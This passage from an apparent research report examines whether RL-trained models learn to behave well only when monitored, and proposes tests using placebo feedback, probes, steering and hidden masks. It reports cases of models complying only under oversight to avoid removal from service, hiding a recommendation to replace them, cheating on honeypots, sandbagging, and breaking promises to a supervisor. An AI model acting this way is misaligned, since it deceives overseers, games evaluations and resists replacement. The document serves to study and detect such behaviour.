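| Sales | 9.9% / 0.0% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Typecheck | 1.0% / 0.0% | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Sandbag | 19.4% / 1.4% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model broke the rule most of the time, even when monitored. Training taught it to comply when monitored, but much of that compliance did not generalize to unmonitored episodes.

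The model's written reasoning suggests why it complies only when monitored. A judge model classified the reasons for compliance in the few compliant episodes before reinforcement learning. In 71% of these episodes in the sales environment and 79% in the sandbag environment, the model complied to avoid removal from service, so that it could keep helping future users. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. If that reasoning depends on a reviewer being present, strengthening it gives the model no reason to comply without one. Reasoning such as "the company policy requires it" would apply with or without a reviewer.

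By the stopping point, a second classifier attributed 92–100% of monitored compliance to reasoning about the consequences of oversight, up from 2–26%. The researchers had not yet checked either classifier against human judgements.

Each trained model also showed a positive flip in the two environments it had not trained in, with averages between 0.42 and 0.92. The flip persisted when the researchers presented the signs of oversight in other forms, but it did not extend to every kind of conflict. In a separate test, an agent summarises a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the agent. The model hid or distorted the recommendation in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning and in 5% to 7.5% afterwards.

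### How far the result depends on the implanted traits

The researchers gave a control model only the 100 examples about signs of oversight before the same reinforcement learning. It developed no flip in the typecheck and sandbag environments. In the sales environment, its four runs ended with flips of 0.06, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.39, all well below those of the model with the traits.

The sales environment is the most informative of the three comparisons because it is the only one in which the control had much compliance left to learn. In the typecheck environment, the control rarely read the information about monitoring and rarely complied, so there was little compliance to spread. In the sandbag environment, it already complied in 95.8% of both monitored and unmonitored episodes before reinforcement learning. In the sales environment, the control's compliance did spread, though unevenly. In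 the run with a flip of 0.31, the flip fell to 0.09 by step 18.

So a positive flip can be temporary, lasting only while unmonitored compliance catches up with monitored compliance. The same may be true of the model with the traits in the sandbag environment, where the flip fell in all four runs and reached zero in two. In the typecheck environment, the average flip stayed steady, but individual runs changed in opposite directions. The flip fell from 0.62 to 0.29 in one run and rose from zero to 0.48 in another, which the rule had stopped at step 4. The sales environment provides the best evidence of a lasting gate, but 20 steps are too few to show what much longer training would do.

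The control also received far less training than the other model, which was trained on about 22 million tokens of synthetic documents. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of additional training. A control trained on the same amount of neutral text would help separate the two.

Attempts to repeat the result on other models, all in the sales environment, had mixed success. With Qwen3.8-27B, the flip rose from 0.03 to between 0.96 and 1.00 in three of four runs. The fourth stopped early at 0.13 but reached 0.87 by step 20. With the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the flip was 0.31 before reinforcement learning and averaged 0.25 afterwards, so training preserved the gate without strengthening it.

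The method failed on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Two of them read the information about monitoring in only 6–10% of episodes and had flips near zero before reinforcement learning. A third complied in about 59% of unmonitored episodes. The largest mostly followed the policy for its own sake and ended with a small flip. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tuned their documents and examples to Kimi, which may explain some of these failures.

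One of the successful Qwen3.8-27B runs complicates the explanation based on reasoning, because it reached a nearly complete flip even though the judge classified 79% to 81% of its monitored compliance as simple policy-following. That is a problem for a claim about scheming, which is defined partly by motive. The run still behaved like a gated policy, which needs no particular motive.

The researchers also chose the wording of users' requests in each environment to maximise the share of oversight-based reasoning and minimise unmonitored compliance before reinforcement learning. They selected the traits because they expected them to lead to a flip. All three environments involve the same basic conflict between a company rule and a user's interests. The experiment therefore shows that such a gate can grow under a neutral score, but not how often this would happen in a typical training run.

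### What carries over to feedback dropout

The Natural Schemers experiment kept monitoring on in every training episode and did not use random withholding. Adding unmonitored episodes would have made no difference if they had not been scored.

Feedback dropout differs because episodes without feedback still count towards the training objective. If unmonitored episodes had been scored for compliance in the same way as monitored ones, the model would have lost reward for breaking the rule in them, and training would have discouraged it from complying only when monitored. The result is therefore not evidence that feedback dropout leads to careless work when the prompt makes clear that feedback is absent.

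It is more relevant to situations that dropout doesn't cover, such as when the test tool is broken but the prompt still lists it. If quick and careful drafts earned the same score in training, the agent's behaviour with the broken tool depends on its earlier tendencies and on how its training generalises, as unmonitored behaviour did here. If quick drafts earned more, the incentive is closer to the one in the gridworld.

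### Released models and signs of testing

A sign of monitoring can also be a sign that the situation is a test. When Mitrani Hadida and colleagues asked their trained sales models whether an episode was an evaluation, the average score for "yes" was 0.69 after monitored episodes and 0.43 after unmonitored ones. The models broke the rule more often in the episodes they were more likely to call real, and they almost never mentioned a test in their reasoning. Researchers studying released models usually vary signs of testing rather than signs of a reviewer, but the two may have different effects.

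*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the clearest example of a change in behaviour. The test used a honeypot, an environment that gives the model an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one condition, the prompt began by stating that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The table shows how often two of Anthropic's models cheated.

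| Model | Without the line | With the line | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 |

If we count not cheating as compliance, the flip is 0.27 for Fable 5.2 and 0.04 for Fable 5.1. The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but its behaviour depended much more on the added line.

The post describes a few days' work on a single environment, and its author calls the results very tentative. The author chose this line because it seemed the most telling of those tested earlier. The author also described Fable 5.2 as "very, very paranoid" in the post's original title, but withdrew that description after a reader's comment. Fable 5.2 cheated in a separate task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a honeypot. One possible interpretation is that the model behaves well when it recognises a certain kind of test,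 and the added line makes the test easier to recognise.

The line might also work as a hint about what the user wants. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%; the strictest version included warnings and a list of forbidden behaviour. Some of that drop could come from the threat of detection, but the prompts also made clear what counted as cheating. The line in the Fable test contained no such instruction, though a model could infer from it that the user cared about conduct as well as the result. A control line that expressed the same concern without mentioning a benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

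In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The tasks were long, and at some point the agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in real use, which is the opposite of the gap a model would show if it behaved well only when evaluated.

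Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models about the evaluation. Telling them only that it was an evaluation had no significant effect. Performance rose substantially when the models were told the true objective and fell substantially when they were told a false one. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may push past a restriction it would respect in ordinary work.

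The two findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the line in the Fable test both announced an evaluation and described what the benchmark measured. That description resembles the statements of an objective that had large effects in the OpenAI study. The models and tasks also differed, and Fable 5.1 barely responded to the same line. But naming the objective of a safety test partly tells the model how to behave, so the OpenAI result is ambiguous in the same way as the Fable result. It shows that the models use information about what a test is for, but not that they behave well only because someone is watching.

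Evidence from another model also suggests that behaviour depends on what a model thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined cases in which Qwen3-32B mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the test was about its safety limits. A single measure of whether a model recognises a test would combine these cases and could hide opposite effects.

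Other studies disagree about whether models usually behave better when they detect a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the research organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. One would expect this from a model that follows the rules when it thinks someone is checking. But Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may also comply more readily with harmful requests in a test, because no real consequences seem to follow. A model that detects a test may infer both that someone will judge its response and that nobody will suffer from it, and these inferences may push its behaviour in opposite directions.

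A high rate of test awareness doesn't show how much safer or less safe a model would be outside a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score that high means that evidence from inside the model linked its awareness to a specific choice. The post argues that Anthropic's published account gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

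## How to test whether a policy switches on the presence of feedback

The difference between a policy's final scores with and without feedback is weak evidence of gating, since a robust policy gains from feedback too. In the drafting example, the robust policy passes 92% of tests with feedback and 72% without, while the gated policy passes 90% and 72%. The robust policy has the larger gap, 20 points compared with 18.

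A small gap isn't reassuring either, because it can hide large effects in opposite directions. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic that predicted failure. When the critic expected a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Let f be the agent's failure rate on its own, r the share of those failures that the critic turned into successes, and d the share of successes that it turned into failures. Then

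change in success rate = f · r − (1 − f) · d

In a pilot on household tasks, f was about 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56. This gives a gain of 4.5 points, but the agent failed more than half of the few tasks it could otherwise do. On question-answering tasks, the same kind of critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, although the critic predicted failures well.

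A test for gating therefore has to separate the effect of expecting feedback from the effect of reading it.

### Comparing the policy with one that never had feedback

The no-feedback deficit deals with part of the problem. As a formula, it is

deficit = A_control − A_policy

where A_control is the accuracy of the policy trained without feedback, and neither policy has feedback in the test.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this comparison in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two models that read images and text, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, to answer questions with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. The training score depended only on the final answer. At 21 points in training, they tested each model on six benchmarks, once with the tool and once with no mention of it. They also trained a second copy of each model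 the same way but without the tool. The table shows the final accuracy of both copies when tested without the tool.

| Model | Trained with the tool | Trained without the tool | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.6% | 64.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.1% | 67.8% | −0.3 |

Across the 21 checkpoints, the two copies of each model differed by nearly two points on average, so these final differences are no larger than usual. Training with the tool apparently left neither model dependent on it. The Qwen2.5-VL result is cleaner because Qwen3-VL's developers had already trained their model on this tool.

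*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) used a similar control with questions about spatial relationships in photographs. An agent that could zoom in during training scored 59.2%, and one that couldn't scored 58.1%. The first agent could still zoom in during the test, but late in training it did so in only about 2% of attempts. The deficit is therefore about −1.1 points, which suggests that early practice with the tool helped slightly. Again, the control had some tool experience, because both agents started from a model that had learned to zoom.

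Feedback dropout makes it harder to choose a comparable policy. A policy that trains on 10,000 episodes with p = 0.3 gets about 3,000 episodes of practice without feedback. A control that trains on 10,000 episodes without feedback gets more than three times as much, and might do better for that reason alone. A second control that trains on only 3,000 episodes without feedback would help. If the policy does worse than the first control but matches the second, the likely cause is too little practice. If it does worse than both, training with feedback has probably done some harm.

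As the median task showed, even a deficit of zero doesn't rule out a gate, because this test uses only prompts that omit the tool.

### Listing a tool and blocking it

A tester might instead leave the tool in the prompt, as in training, and block calls to it. Ma and colleagues tried this as a possible way to measure what the models could do without the tool. The accuracies below are much lower than the final ones above, so they were probably measured before the reinforcement learning.

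| Model | No tool in the prompt | Tool listed but blocked | Tool working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

The blocked condition is a misleading baseline because it lowers Qwen3-VL's accuracy to 13 points below what the model scores with no tool in the prompt. The working tool adds 8.2 points over the no-tool prompt, but seems to add 21.2 when compared with the blocked condition.

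The blocked condition is, however, a useful test for gating because it resembles a broken tool that the prompt still lists. A gated policy should do worse in this condition than when the prompt lists no tool. But a policy that isn't gated might also do worse, even if it prepares just as carefully, because it may use up its response on calls that return nothing or handle an unfamiliar error badly.

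Ma and colleagues also divided the gap between accuracy with and without the tool into four parts:

gap = call gain + listing gain − call harm − listing harm

The call terms count questions whose outcome changed when the model called the tool, and the listing terms count those whose outcome changed when the prompt listed the tool but the model never called it. Listing harm is the term most relevant to gating, because the tool's output can't have caused it. Listing harm fell during training in Qwen2.5-VL and was only about one percentage point in Qwen3-VL.

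Training made Qwen2.5-VL less sensitive to the tool's presence, whereas a model learning to switch behaviour based on that presence would become more sensitive to it. But every training prompt listed the tool, so training never rewarded the model for behaving differently when the tool was not listed. Listing harm is also an imperfect measure because the model chooses when to call the tool, so the questions on which it makes no call are not a random sample.

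### Comparing first drafts

A comparison of first drafts avoids this selection problem. The tester shows or removes the presence cue at random and records what the policy writes before any feedback could arrive. Let Z be 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and let Y be some measure of the draft. The effect of the cue is

τ = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Because the tester sets Z at random, differences between tasks can affect τ only by chance. For a robust policy, τ should be close to zero on any measure of care.

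The most important measure is accuracy, which the tester can measure by running the hidden tests on the draft without showing the policy the results. Length is easy to measure but ambiguous, since a shorter draft may be more efficient. Self-checking is more informative than length, and a judge can record whether the policy worked through an example or considered unusual inputs before it answered. The judge shouldn't know which condition a draft came from, so the tester should delete the tool line and any mention of the tool from the transcript.

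The result can depend on how responses are classified. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured how 35 models responded to harmful requests under different framings. When they classified the responses by keywords, one of 140 comparisons was statistically significant, compared with 21 when a language model classified them. Counting phrases such as "let me check" could similarly miss a change in how carefully a policy works.

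The tester also has to decide where the draft ends. A policy with a test tool may call it after writing three lines, while a policy without one writes a complete function. Comparing the two texts would then mostly measure when the policy made its first call. One solution is to require a complete answer in both conditions before the tool becomes available. This is slightly artificial, so it is worth checking that the result also holds when the policy behaves as it usually does.

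Adding a tool description can itself lower accuracy, as Paturi and colleagues found with tools irrelevant to the question. The tester can measure τ in the same model before and after feedback training to find out how much the training contributed. If the cue lowers draft accuracy by 4 points before training and by 15 points after it, training added 11 points. As another control, the tester can list an unrelated tool in the prompt. If that line has the same effect as the test tool's line, the policy is probably reacting to tools in general and not to the prospect of feedback.

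The test can find only gates that depend on the cues it varies. A policy that relies on the type of task or the number of turns will show no effect when the tester changes only the tool line.

### Varying the marker and the content separately

A crossed design varies the marker and the content of feedback independently to show how the policy responds to each. The marker is everything that normally identifies feedback, including the tool's line in the prompt and the heading "Test results:" above each message. The content is the information that helps the policy correct its work.

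In the median task, real feedback has both the marker and the content. Placebo feedback has the marker, but its only message is that the test run has finished and its log is unavailable. In the condition with feedback but no marker, the prompt lists no tool, and an ordinary sentence after the draft states that the function returned 3 for [4, 1, 3, 2] when the correct answer was 2.5. The last condition has neither marker nor content. The table gives the predicted share of tests passed in each condition, using the figures from the drafting example.

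| Condition | Robust policy | Gated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | careful draft, then a repair: 92% | quick draft, then a repair: 90% |
| Placebo feedback | careful draft: 72% | quick draft: 32% |
| Feedback without its marker | careful draft, then a repair: 92% | careful draft, then a repair: 92% |
| None | careful draft: 72% | careful draft: 72% |

The two policies differ mainly in the placebo condition. A single number can summarise the pattern:

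interaction = (real − placebo) − (unmarked − none)

This is 0 for the robust policy and 58 − 20 = 38 points for the gated one.

The individual results are still worth reading, because a different fault can also produce a positive interaction. Suppose a policy always drafts carefully but has learned to act on an error report only when it appears under the usual heading. It would pass 92% of tests with real feedback and 72% in the other three conditions, for an interaction of 20 points, even though it takes the same care with its first draft in all four.

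Placebo messages need careful wording. "All tests passed" would be a false report, and a robust policy could reasonably stop work after reading it. A message can also disrupt the policy even if it contains no information. Vasudev and colleagues compared their critic's interventions with equally frequent interventions at random moments. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of questions when left alone, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruption, not from poor timing. These interventions undid the agent's last action, so they were more disruptive than a placebo message would be.

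In another test, the researchers kept the critic but removed the text of its warning. Success rose from 49.7% to 52.0% for Qwen-3-8B and fell from 71.0% to 68.7% for GLM-4.7. So a drop in the placebo condition could come from a careless draft or from a distracting message. Testers can distinguish the two by examining the first drafts, which are written before the message arrives. This also reveals a gate in a policy that drafts quickly, notices that the placebo is useless and then checks its work.

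Yu and colleagues included messages much like placebos in their experiments, as did *Knowing When to Ask*, and Mittal and colleagues tested each kind of model under each kind of feedback. None of these experiments varied marker and content independently.

### How many episodes a test needs

To compare two success rates q₁ and q₂ with equal numbers of independent episodes, the number needed in each arm is approximately

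n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 70% and 65%, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

The number of episodes needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a difference between 70% and 67.5% takes about 5,400 episodes per arm, while detecting the difference between 72% and 32% in the example takes only about 20. With 32 tasks per arm, as in the *SafeBranch* tests, two independent groups would need to differ by about 33 points.

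An interaction combines the random error of four success rates, so it takes more episodes to measure. To detect an interaction of five percentage points at similar rates, a tester needs about 2,740 episodes in each condition, or nearly 11,000 in all.

Running the same tasks in both arms can reduce the number of episodes needed, depending on how often a task's outcome differs between the arms. If 10% of tasks succeed only without the cue and 5% succeed only with it, about 470 pairs of episodes are enough to detect the five-point difference in success rate. This advantage disappears if outcomes vary mostly by chance. If every task had a 70% chance of success without the cue and a 65% chance with it, and each run were independent, the test would need about 1,380 pairs.

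Vasudev and colleagues give a useful example of how to report these limits. With 202 tasks and three random seeds, their experiment could reliably detect only changes of about four points or larger. Their one clear improvement from the critic was 2.8 points, so they treat it as evidence of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size.

With 1,370 episodes per arm and success rates near these, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 3.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, so an observed difference of zero would not rule out a small gate. Running more episodes would give a more precise estimate, but only for that one trained policy. To learn whether feedback dropout tends to produce gates, researchers would have to repeat the training several times, since the same method can give different results between runs.

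Measuring many things raises the chance of a false positive. If a tester compares twenty independent features of the drafts at the 5% level, on average one will appear to differ even if the policy ignores the cue. Choosing the main measure in advance avoids this. A tester can also miss a real switch if the tasks are so easy that a quick draft passes every test, or if averaging hides opposite effects.

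### Probes and interventions

Behavioural tests show whether a cue changes what a policy writes. Examining the network's activations may show how. The usual first step is a linear probe, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates two kinds of prompt. For the mask, a tester could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the presence cue and average the difference between their activations:

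v = average of [a(cue present) − a(cue absent)]

Here a is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. The probe scores a new prompt by projecting that prompt's activations onto v. Success would be unsurprising, because the network has just processed text that contains the cue.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this method to look for signs that models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt had wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested the probes on benchmark questions and real conversations. In all six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example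 of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

The probe scores barely predicted whether a model's response showed signs of test awareness. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no such signs. Searching a policy's reasoning for remarks about missing feedback could similarly find nothing even if the network detects the cue.

Probes can also detect a prompt's format instead of its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from users' messages. Devbunova then rewrote users' messages in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten messages.

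The second probe may not have learned the purpose of a prompt either. All the prompts in its deployment class came from one collection of conversations, so it could have learned to recognise that source instead. The same problem would arise with the mask if feedback were more common on programming tasks, because a probe might then detect programming rather than feedback. Matched pairs with the same task in both versions make this less likely.

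As Huang and Chang's shape-counting model showed, a probe can read information that a network doesn't use. A tester therefore also has to change the representation and see whether behaviour changes. One method, steering, adds the probe's direction to the activations as the model writes:

a_new = a + α · m · v / |v|

where m is the average length of the activation vectors and α sets the strength. For a gated policy, the tester would keep the prompt fixed and push the activations towards "feedback present". Drafts should become quicker and less accurate even though the prompt lists no tool. A push in the opposite direction should make drafts more careful when the prompt does list one.

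Heidari and colleagues found that steering models towards "evaluation" made them more likely to say they were in a test. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating rose by up to about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The probe's direction could therefore affect what models said, even though the probe's scores predicted this poorly.

Nayan and colleagues tested for effects on other behaviour by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once and measuring how often it complied with 200 harmful requests. The compliance rate changed by 7.5 percentage points, falling when they steered towards ordinary use and rising when they steered towards evaluation. Steering also made the model worse at telling test transcripts from real ones, lowering its AUROC by up to 0.123. Random vectors matched to the steering vector had none of these effects, which is good evidence that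 the specific direction mattered.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Nayan and colleagues steered three other models at a single layer, AUROC changed by no more than 0.017, but the information may be spread over several layers, or the models may be able to reach the same decision another way.

Strong steering brings the opposite risk, that the tester mistakes damage to the model for gating. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as an average activation vector, and Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. A damaged model that writes short, inaccurate drafts would look just like one that has switched to quick drafting. The tester should therefore check that the same intervention leaves unrelated tasks unaffected, and that steering in the other direction improves drafts.

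### Trying the tests on a policy with a known gate

Before relying on any of these tests, a researcher can try them on a policy deliberately trained to switch its behaviour. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) showed how to build one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by training a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. In the coding version, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote code like that of a one-billion-parameter model when the prompt lacked the password.

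The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on demonstrations could also unlock abilities they had hidden behind a different password. Such a gate can be easy to remove, at least for someone with good demonstrations.

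Later work used similar models to test methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on one correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of sandbagging models. But it sometimes also improved ordinary models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding noise to a network made sandbagging models more accurate and ordinary models less accurate.

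With feedback dropout, removing the tool line from the prompt may be enough to reveal a hidden ability, so a tester has less need for other ways to uncover it. Planted gates, which are switches trained into a policy on purpose, are more useful for calibrating the test. A researcher could train one policy to write quick drafts when the prompt lists the test tool and careful drafts otherwise, and another to write careful drafts every time. A good test should flag the first and clear the second. Training more policies that switch on only 10% or 25% of tasks would show how weak a gate can be before the test misses it. Gates that arise in reinforcement learning may be less clean than planted ones, so passing this check is necessary but not sufficient to show that the test works on them.

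### Changing what the policy expects

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a method to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. The method changes the model's beliefs but not the prompt. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.

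Both copies then attempted a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool. The researchers used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. At a late checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

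For their tests of coding style, the researchers express such gaps in log-odds:

Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates in the two copies. On this scale, the gap in broken promises is about 4.2 at the late checkpoint and 0.7 at the early one. Log-odds make it easier to compare behaviours that are very common or very rare to begin with.

The method also did fairly well on models with known aims. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for each on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the method.

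To test for gating, a researcher could replace beliefs about the grader with beliefs about two test tools, A and B. The researcher would train one copy of the policy on documents in which A always returns results and B never does, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Both copies would then get the same prompt, which lists tool A, and the researcher would compare how often their first drafts include self-checking. If the policy prepares less when it expects feedback, the first copy should check its work less often. Since both sets of documents discuss both tools, a general change in attention to testing should affect the copies equally.

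In this version, no difference in the prompts can explain the result. But it would miss a policy that has learned to respond to the words "run_tests" regardless of what it believes about the tool. It also takes a lot of work. Højmark and colleagues trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of documents and had to revise their documents and training extensively to get reliable results. In some environments, the models rarely recalled what they had learned, so a null result could mean that the belief never affected how the model did the task.

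Fine-tuning can have side effects too. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promise much less often than the original model, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. The informative comparison is therefore between the two copies, not with the original. A developer who can fine-tune the model could probably use this method as a second test, after a randomised comparison of first drafts, but applying it to feedback is still only a proposal.

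### When the model recognises the test

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt partly because models can recognise such a statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 inferred that the conflict between grader and user was a test, and wrote code in the user's preferred style. A policy that recognises a test of whether it switches behaviour might likewise draft carefully only during the test.

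The risk is greatest when the model is told in the prompt to expect feedback that never comes. A model that sees the same odd placebo in every episode may conclude that someone is staging the failures. Realistic errors such as timeouts help, as does mixing the failures in among episodes where the tool works. But mixing makes the test much larger. If only 5% of episodes contain a failure, collecting 1,370 failures takes about 27,400 episodes.

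A first-draft comparison is harder for the policy to recognise as a test, because the policy finishes its draft before it could notice that feedback is missing, and the tester can end the episode there. The prompts must still look ordinary, so the tester should take both versions from formats that the policy encounters in normal use. A developer with a deployed agent can also examine real outages. These are not randomised and may coincide with heavy traffic or unusual tasks, but they can show whether a gate found in testing also affects real work.

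## Whether hiding the withholding from the model helps

A gated policy relies on some cue to whether feedback is on, so a developer might try to prevent the gating by keeping that cue out of the policy's input during training. The developer could try to hide that training ever withholds feedback, which episodes this affects, or that an expected message has not arrived.

Hiding from the model that feedback is sometimes withheld achieves little. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to the scores it earns, so if careless drafts lose points in 30% of episodes, the policy adapts to that rate whether or not anyone has told the model about it. Warning the model in every prompt that the test tool sometimes fails would do no harm, because the warning would be the same in every episode and so couldn't help the policy tell them apart.

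A developer also cannot hide the absence itself if feedback is informative. To use an error report, a policy must act differently than it would after an empty message. A developer could forge messages that look real, but forgeries make the real messages less reliable.

Hiding which episodes are affected is more promising, at least until the policy has finished its first draft.

### Drawing the mask after the first draft

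Suppose the software waits until the policy has written a complete draft, and only then decides at random whether the test tool will work. Let x be everything the policy has read by that point, d the draft and M the mask. If M is independent of both x and d, Bayes' rule gives

P(d | x, M) = π(d | x) · P(M | x, d) / P(M | x) = π(d | x)

The two probabilities of M cancel because neither the prompt nor the draft affects them. For any given prompt, the policy's drafts therefore have the same distribution whether or not the episode includes feedback.

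This changes what training rewards. For each prompt, the expected score is

Σ_d π(d | x) · [(1 − p) · V_on(x, d) + p · V_off(x, d)]

where V_on and V_off are the expected final scores that follow from draft d with and without feedback. With an announced mask, the policy could choose one draft to maximise V_on and another to maximise V_off. Here it has to choose a single draft for both, and the expected score is highest when it always writes the draft with the largest value in the brackets, which is the one that is best on average.

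The proof requires the mask to be independent of what the policy can see before drafting, so a mask drawn at the start of the episode would work just as well if it left no trace in the prompt. Drawing it late is safer because software cannot leak a value that does not exist yet. But a late draw does not help if the dropout rate varies with the type of task, because the policy can read the task. It also fails if the policy can call the tool before drafting, see whether anything comes back, and adjust its effort. To prevent this, the software has to block the tool until the draft is complete or draw a new mask for every call.

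The proof also covers only the first draft. If the mask stays fixed for the whole episode, a few steps without feedback can be enough to reveal it to the model, and later drafts may then differ.

### How often feedback has to fail

In the earlier drafting example, a quick draft scores 0.08 more than a careful one with feedback and 0.30 less without it. If the policy cannot tell which kind of episode it is in, careful drafting earns more when

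0.30 · p > 0.08 · (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 8/38, or about 0.21. More generally, if a quick draft gains g with feedback and loses l without it, the threshold is g / (g + l). The table compares the best policies under an announced and a hidden mask.

| p | Best score, announced mask | Best score, hidden mask | Best first draft, hidden mask | Cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.852 | 0.822 | quick | 0.030 |
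| 0.2 | 0.824 | 0.764 | quick | 0.060 |
| 0.3 | 0.796 | 0.740 | careful | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.700 | careful | 0.040 |

At p = 0.3, hiding the mask lowers the training score by 0.056 compared with the gated optimum, but the policy scores 0.60 instead of 0.30 when a tool listed in the prompt turns out to be broken. An announced mask can't produce this result at any dropout rate, because when the policy is told that feedback is on, a quick draft always earns 0.08 more.

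Hiding the mask lowers scores in episodes without feedback if p is too low. At p = 0.1, the best hidden-mask policy writes quick drafts everywhere and scores 0.30 when feedback is missing. With an announced mask, the best policy writes careful drafts in those episodes and scores 0.60. A developer who hides the mask but withholds feedback only occasionally may therefore get a policy that is careless in every episode.

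The threshold also varies between tasks. Suppose that on an easier task a quick draft passes 60% of the tests without feedback, instead of 32%, with everything else the same. Without feedback, the quick draft then scores only 0.02 below the careful one, and the threshold rises to 0.8. A policy trained at p = 0.3 would write quick drafts on that task and careful ones on the original task. This would not be a gate, because the policy would be responding to how much a careful draft helps on each task and not to whether feedback is present.

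GRPO can also move the threshold. In the earlier example with two quick and two careful drafts per group, dividing by the standard deviation gave the 0.08 and 0.30 advantages equal weight. If the software draws one hidden mask for each such group, training favours careful drafting only if more than half of the groups lack feedback. At p = 0.3, it would favour quick drafts even though careful ones have the higher average score.

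Ordinary variation in scores weakens this distortion. If the scores of drafts of the same type vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.25. Drawing a separate mask for each attempt and comparing all attempts in the group keeps the threshold close to 0.21, but the random choice of mask then adds noise to the scores. *Reframe*, the image-cropping method described earlier, compares attempts only with others that drew the same outcome, which reduces the noise but brings back the distortion.

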